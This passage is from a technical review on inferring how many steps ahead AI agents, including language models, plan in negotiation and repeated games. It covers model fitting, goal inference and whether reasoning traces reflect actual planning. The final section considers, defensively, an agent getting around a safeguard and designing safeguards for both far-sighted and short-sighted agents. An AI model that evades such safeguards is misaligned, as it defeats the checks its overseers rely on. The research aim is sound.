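In bargaining, language models often take longer to agree than theory predicts. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which the buyer had private information about demand. The models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in an equilibrium where both sides anticipate later offers. The delay could occur because the models don't foresee later offers or because they use early offers to explore. The most capable models took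 more rounds than the least capable (3.25 versus 2.75) but created more value before accounting for losses from delay.

The results suggest that the models took some account of the future. The two sides' patience explained most of the variation in how they divided the gains, and patience matters only if there may be later rounds. But a model could produce the same pattern without working through any future offers if it had learnt that impatient negotiators concede more. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. A player can avoid this error without looking ahead, by checking the current contract.

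Repeated games with a known last round seem to offer a simple test of backward induction. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma and found three patterns:

- Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57 per cent of the time in the last round.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth.
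- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time in every round.

None of these patterns establishes how many steps ahead a model looks. The Claude models' cooperation in the last round reflects their preferences or habits, because no later rounds remain to consider. Gemini 3 Pro behaved like a player in Heller's model who notices the end when one round remains, but a player with full look-ahead might do the same if it expected its opponent to keep cooperating until then. GPT-5 Nano's constant defection is consistent with both full backward induction and considering only the current round.

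Teo's working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a similar problem with older Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a ten-round game, each of four players could keep tokens or contribute them to a fund that benefited everyone. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but did not reduce their contributions in a clearly marked last round. Teo concludes that the models respond to the type of game rather than reasoning back from its end. Short look-ahead alone would not explain the result, because a selfish player who considered only the current round would never contribute.

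Players can reason back from the last round only if they know which round is last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that used backward induction as the standard for judging cooperation, although the models were never told that the game had 15 rounds. Cooperation can be an equilibrium when players do not know when the game will end, so the models' cooperation was not evidence that they failed to look ahead.

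### Whether a trace is a record of look-ahead

A reasoning trace can contain more look-ahead than the model uses, as in four-in-a-row. A model may also mention the end of a game without changing its play. In tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an OpenAI model mentioned the time horizon in 558 of its explanations and cooperated in 508 of those cases. The model may have considered the horizon and cooperated anyway, but the mentions don't show how the horizon affected its decisions.

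A trace can also leave out look-ahead that does affect the choice. GPT-5.1 responded to a payoff two or three plies away without writing any reasoning, and Leela's chess network looks ahead without writing anything. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) studied what language models compute before they produce their next token. This computation mainly concerned the next few tokens in models trained on grammar tasks, but also carried information about later decisions in models trained to find paths. These distances are in tokens and cannot be converted into plies, but they are further evidence that a model can look further ahead than its written plan does.

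Some reasoning traces match behaviour closely. When Zhang and Sarkar described the opponent, the level in the model's written reasoning was nearly always the level it played. The two differed in some trials where the model had to infer the opponent's level. In the game with requests from 50 to 70, the models correctly predicted what a level-9 opponent would ask for, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70 instead of the best response of 50. The mistake lost them only four points, so it may have been a minor slip rather than a failure to reason. Zhang and Sarkar measured only whether the reasoning and the choice agreed, not whether one caused the other.

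The depth that affects a model's choice can therefore be greater or less than the depth written in its trace. The trace is more informative about which moves the model considered, since Chen and colleagues could predict choices better when they knew the candidate moves. If researchers have the full trace and can make the model continue from an edited version, they can test the influence of deeper lines by removing them. When a model returns only a summary, researchers have to infer depth from its choices, as they do with people.

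## Choosing a depth and a stopping rule for a model of an AI agent

If an agent's code specifies its look-ahead, a modeller can read the depth and the stopping rule there. For other agents, including most language models, the modeller has to infer both from the agent's moves. Several combinations usually fit the same moves, and they may predict different behaviour once the situation changes.

### Fitting models to observed play

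A reasonable procedure is to:

1. list the candidate models, each with a stopping rule, horizon values and beliefs about the opponent, and include explanations other than short look-ahead, such as random error, poor memory or a different goal;
2. find positions where the candidates predict different moves, and observe the agent there;
3. simulate players who follow each candidate, and check that the fitting method can tell which candidate produced which moves;
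4. fit the candidates to some of the agent's games and compare their predictions on the others;
5. keep every candidate that predicts about as well as the best one, and report what each implies for the situation of interest.

Several rules fit an agent that guesses with eight items left in the nine-item game but plays correctly with four. With payoffs of 200 and 50 and no deduction for the first ply, they include a fixed depth of two plies, a budget of 40 positions, and a full-value rule that deducts 40 for each further ply. Even a thousand more games from the same two positions would not show which of these rules the agent uses.

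Six items would help, because a three-ply search is then enough to find the right move by elimination. An agent with a budget of 40 positions can complete this search, which takes 29. A full-value agent also completes it, because the 100 gained from the right move exceeds the 80 deducted for the two extra plies (counting only the planning for the current move). A two-ply agent still guesses and is right one time in three. Either of the other agents is therefore 27 times as likely to make three correct moves in a row.

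Each candidate also needs a small probability of error, or a single mistake will rule it out. Without it, even the limited foresight model that fitted best in Rampal's experiments would give zero probability to 1.4 per cent of the games from the first experiment.

The simulations in step 3 can show that a test cannot measure depth at all. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, simulated players who looked one, two or three steps ahead in a clicking task like the spider maze, then tried to recover the number of steps from the clicks. With a two-level maze, their method was right 33 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy was 69 per cent with five levels and 72 per cent with six. The simulated players followed the assumed model exactly, so accuracy would probably be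 lower for real agents.

Dubey and colleagues also varied how many revealed values a player could remember. A player who forgets a distant reward acts much like one who never looked that far, and *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats limited memory as a separate cause of apparently irrational behaviour. With five levels, the method recovered both look-ahead and memory 88 per cent of the time. With two levels, its overall accuracy across six kinds of player was only one in six, even though it identified every player with the shortest look-ahead and memory. It must therefore have given that same answer for all players. A recovery check should cover every candidate, since testing only that kind of player would have missed the failure.

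Step 4 guards against overfitting, but it can't distinguish between models that make the same predictions in every condition tested. Holding out a whole type of position, opponent or payoff is better than holding out random games. AI agents are easier to test this way than people, because a modeller can often run the same agent from the same position many times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and change one condition at a time.

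### Inferring a goal and a planning budget together

If the modeller does not know the agent's goal either, assuming the wrong depth can lead them to infer the wrong goal. Suppose a player with eight items left removes one, the opponent removes three, and the player then removes three of the remaining four. An observer wants to know whether the player is trying to win or to lose, perhaps to please a child. If the observer assumes full look-ahead, they will conclude from the first move that the player wants to lose, since a player who wanted to win would have removed three. But the player's next move forces a win, which a player trying to lose would not do.

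An observer who allows for a two-ply player can explain both moves. Suppose this observer initially considers the four combinations of goal and depth equally likely, and expects players to choose at random between moves that look equally good. The probability that the player wants to win falls from one half to one third after the first move, then rises to one after the second, because the only remaining explanation is a short-sighted player who wants to win.

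Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Researchers usually allow for mistakes with the quantal response formula, which they call Boltzmann rationality. Under this formula, the chance of a mistake depends on how much value the agent loses by making it, but not on how hard it is to avoid. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would have to estimate the value of its actions perfectly.

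*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem with an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star when the route to it is easy to find. When that route is equally long but takes more search to find, the agent goes to the blue star. An observer who assumed full look-ahead and saw only the second choice would conclude that the agent prefers blue.

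Their model infers the agent's goal and its planning budget together. The probability that the agent chooses action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = Σ p(β | η) π(a | s; R, β),

where the sum runs over possible budgets β. R is the agent's goal, expressed as rewards, and π is the probability that a planner with that goal and budget would choose a. The term p(β | η) is the probability that the agent uses budget β, so the model can represent an agent that plans further on some moves than on others. The researchers look for the R and η that best explain all the observed actions. This takes little extra computation if the planner improves its answer step by step, because one run to the largest budget also gives the choices for all the smaller ones.

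Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead while heading for one of five maze exits. It recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of actions in new positions. The Boltzmann model predicted 20 per cent, and a model that assumed 20 steps for every agent predicted 16 per cent. The Boltzmann model's estimates did not differ significantly between the five agents. However, the method was given the formula that the agents used for their horizon values, which a modeller would rarely know. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards, so a method can infer the depth correctly and still get the goal wrong.

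The method helped less with human behaviour. In chess, the budget was the number of simulations in a Monte Carlo tree search. With budgets fitted separately for players of different strength, the model predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.6 per cent when everyone had 100 simulations and 42.1 per cent with no search. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, stronger opponents and slower games, as expected if they reflect real planning. But the researchers took the goal of winning as given and fitted the position values beforehand, so this did not test joint inference. In a game about describing colours, where the budget counted levels of reasoning about the listener, the method predicted about as well as the Boltzmann model.

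### Goals from failed plans

An agent with a limited budget may also start acting before it has a complete plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches a random number of positions, follows the most promising partial plan, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps many guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, extends them as the agent acts, and gives more weight to those that match its actions.

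In one maze, an agent collects a key, finds it needs a second one, and turns back. The method switches to the correct goal at that point. A Boltzmann observer continues to favour the wrong goal, because it treats turning back as a likely random error. Eight people judged the agent's goal on ten routes, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the method's and 0.51 with the Boltzmann observer's.

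Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the method on agents whose planning did not match its assumptions. The table shows how often the method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the agent's actions.

| Agents observed | Maze with keys, three goals | Building words from blocks, five goals |
|---|---|---|
| Planned as assumed | 73% | 87% |
| Searched about 8 positions on average instead of 38 | 53% | 70% |
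| Planned optimally | 80% | 80% |
| Estimated distance to the goal differently | 90% (better estimates) | 43% (cruder estimates) |
| People | 79% | 73% |

Overestimating the agent's search budget reduced accuracy by 17 to 20 percentage points, while observing optimal planners changed it by 7 points in either direction. Part of the larger drop may occur because agents that search very little behave more randomly and are harder to interpret under any model. Crude distance estimates, which serve as horizon values here, reduced accuracy the most, so a modeller who tests several depths should also test several horizon values. Later models, such as the one in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), combine a limited search budget with Boltzmann noise in the choice of action.

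### Why goals and depth remain hard to separate

*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) proves that any policy that is optimal for one discount factor is also optimal for every larger one, under some other rewards. If the modeller allows any rewards, behaviour in a single environment that fits a short horizon therefore also fits a longer one. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by watching the agent in several environments where its goal stays the same, as with the two stars.

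Xu and colleagues also inferred rewards and horizon together in four navigation tasks. For each of 20 discount factors, they fitted rewards to 80 per cent of the data, then chose the factor that best predicted the rest. The expert's true discount factor was 0.99, but a lower one gave better predictions in all four tasks because a shorter horizon reduces overfitting. The horizon that predicts best may be shorter than the agent's own, so modellers who use it for prediction should not report it as a measurement of the agent's horizon.

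*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that very mild errors in the assumed planner, the link between goals and behaviour, can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), no realistic model is entirely free of such errors. An agent may also seem short-sighted because it is wrong about its surroundings, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges agents against their own apparent beliefs as well as the true environment.

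These problems are good reasons to report several goals, each with the depth it requires, when the data fit more than one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) takes this approach for people with false beliefs or inconsistent preferences, because a few actions are often consistent with several sets of preferences.

### What the wrong stopping rule can cost

A wrong stopping rule can substantially reduce a modeller's payoff even when the goal is clear and the model fits every observed game. In Rampal's version of the nine-item game, a player gets 500 for winning as first player, 200 for winning as second, and 50 for losing. A modeller who knows the winning strategy should go first if more than half of opponents look only two plies ahead, because those opponents err two times in three.

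Suppose all the opponents in the test games guessed with eight items left and played correctly with four. They may search to a fixed depth of two plies, or they may weigh the value of planning against a penalty of 40 per ply. In the second case, if the stakes rise tenfold and the penalty doesn't, they search far enough to find the winning move instead of guessing. The table shows the modeller's average payoff.

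| Stakes and choice | Opponents always look two plies ahead | Opponents weigh a cost of 40 per ply |
|---|---|---|
| Normal stakes, go first | 350 | 350 |
| Normal stakes, go second | 200 | 200 |
| Tenfold stakes, go first | 3,500 | 500 |
| Tenfold stakes, go second | 2,000 | 2,000 |

At normal stakes, the modeller should go first under either rule, and nothing in the test games favours one rule over the other. At tenfold stakes, the modeller should go first if the agent's depth is fixed and second if the agent follows the cost rule. Assuming the wrong rule lowers the payoff by 1,500 in either case, so a modeller who cares only about the average payoff should go first if a fixed depth is more likely. A modeller who dislikes risk would need stronger evidence of a fixed depth before going first.

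The modeller could find out with less effort by doubling the stakes first. The right move would then gain 200, more than the 120 that the search costs, so opponents who weigh that cost would stop making the mistake.

### Higher stakes, more time and better tools

Changing the speed or the position can also distinguish the stopping rules. The next table compares how often three kinds of agent that behave identically in the original test err as second mover. The budget is a time limit that lets an agent examine 40 positions at normal speed.

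| Situation | Fixed depth of two plies | Budget of 40 positions | Cost of 40 per ply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight items left, original test | 2 in 3 | 2 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| Six items left | 2 in 3 | never | never |
| Eight items left, tenfold stakes | 2 in 3 | 2 in 3 | never |
| Eight items left, planning three times as fast | 2 in 3 | never | never |

The error rate drops suddenly in this example. *Principles of frugal inference and control* (2024) finds an abrupt change in a different setting, where an agent has no opponent and is penalised for the information it extracts from its observations. As the penalty rises, the agent's best behaviour switches to a different kind, in which it leaves some uncertainty unresolved and compensates with physical effort. A modeller who draws a smooth line through a few test results could miss such a change.

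An AI agent may not respond to high stakes as a person would. A chess program with a fixed time limit searches no deeper in a world championship than in a casual game, unless somebody changes the setting. A language model agent might treat a task differently if told that the stakes are high, but the modeller would have to test this. The relevant stakes are those that affect the agent's planning, which may differ from what its users stand to gain or lose.

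Developers often set the planning budget directly. In the system described in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the agent's instructions include its total budget. The system sends the agent an update after each tenth of the budget is used, and an instruction to finish when nine-tenths is used. A larger budget makes such an agent stop later, so a depth measured with a smaller budget may be too low. But agents do not always use extra thinking to look further ahead. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, did not do so in the four-in-a-row tournament.

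Better tools can make a measured depth irrelevant. If an agent with a depth of one ply can use a program that identifies five items as a losing position, it plays perfectly from six, seven or eight items without looking further ahead. The modeller should then test the agent and its tools together, as a new agent.

Tests can also reveal only some of what an agent will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well past behaviour alone can predict an agent's actions in a new environment, assuming that a world model guides those actions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent only has to reach goals with its next action, even perfect performance reveals nothing about the probabilities it assigns to the results of its actions. Tests made up of such tasks are therefore a poor basis for predicting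 what the agent will do when it has to plan several steps.

### Full foresight as a cautious default

A modeller who can't establish an agent's depth could assume that it looks ahead to the end of the game. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who chooses the best strategy against a perfect opponent is guaranteed to do at least as well against any weaker one. In the nine-item game at tenfold stakes, going second earns 2,000 whichever rule the opponent follows.

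Assuming full foresight also guards against tests that underestimate the agent. For example, a modeller who treated the mistakes of Leela's chess network as a permanent limit would be unprepared for the same network with a larger search budget.

But securing the guarantee means missing the chance to exploit the opponent's errors. Going second gives up 1,500 on average if the opponent only ever looks two plies ahead. Assuming full foresight also doesn't help choose a move when every move loses against correct play, as with nine items left.

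Outside win-or-lose games, assuming full foresight may not be cautious. In the prisoner's dilemma with countermoves, a modeller who assumed full foresight would expect mutual cooperation to last, but a one-ply player would defect. The same problem arises if a developer relies on a penalty at the end of a long task to deter an agent that does not look that far ahead. Assuming full foresight can also make an agent's mistakes look deliberate, as with the player who seemed to want to lose.

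The default should therefore depend on which error would do the most harm. If the main danger is that the agent will get around a safeguard, it makes sense to design the safeguard for an agent that looks ahead to the end of the interaction, even if the agent seemed short-sighted in tests. If the safeguard works only when the agent foresees a consequence, the modeller should assume the shortest look-ahead that fits the data. Some safeguards can fail in both ways, so the modeller has to check them against both assumptions.
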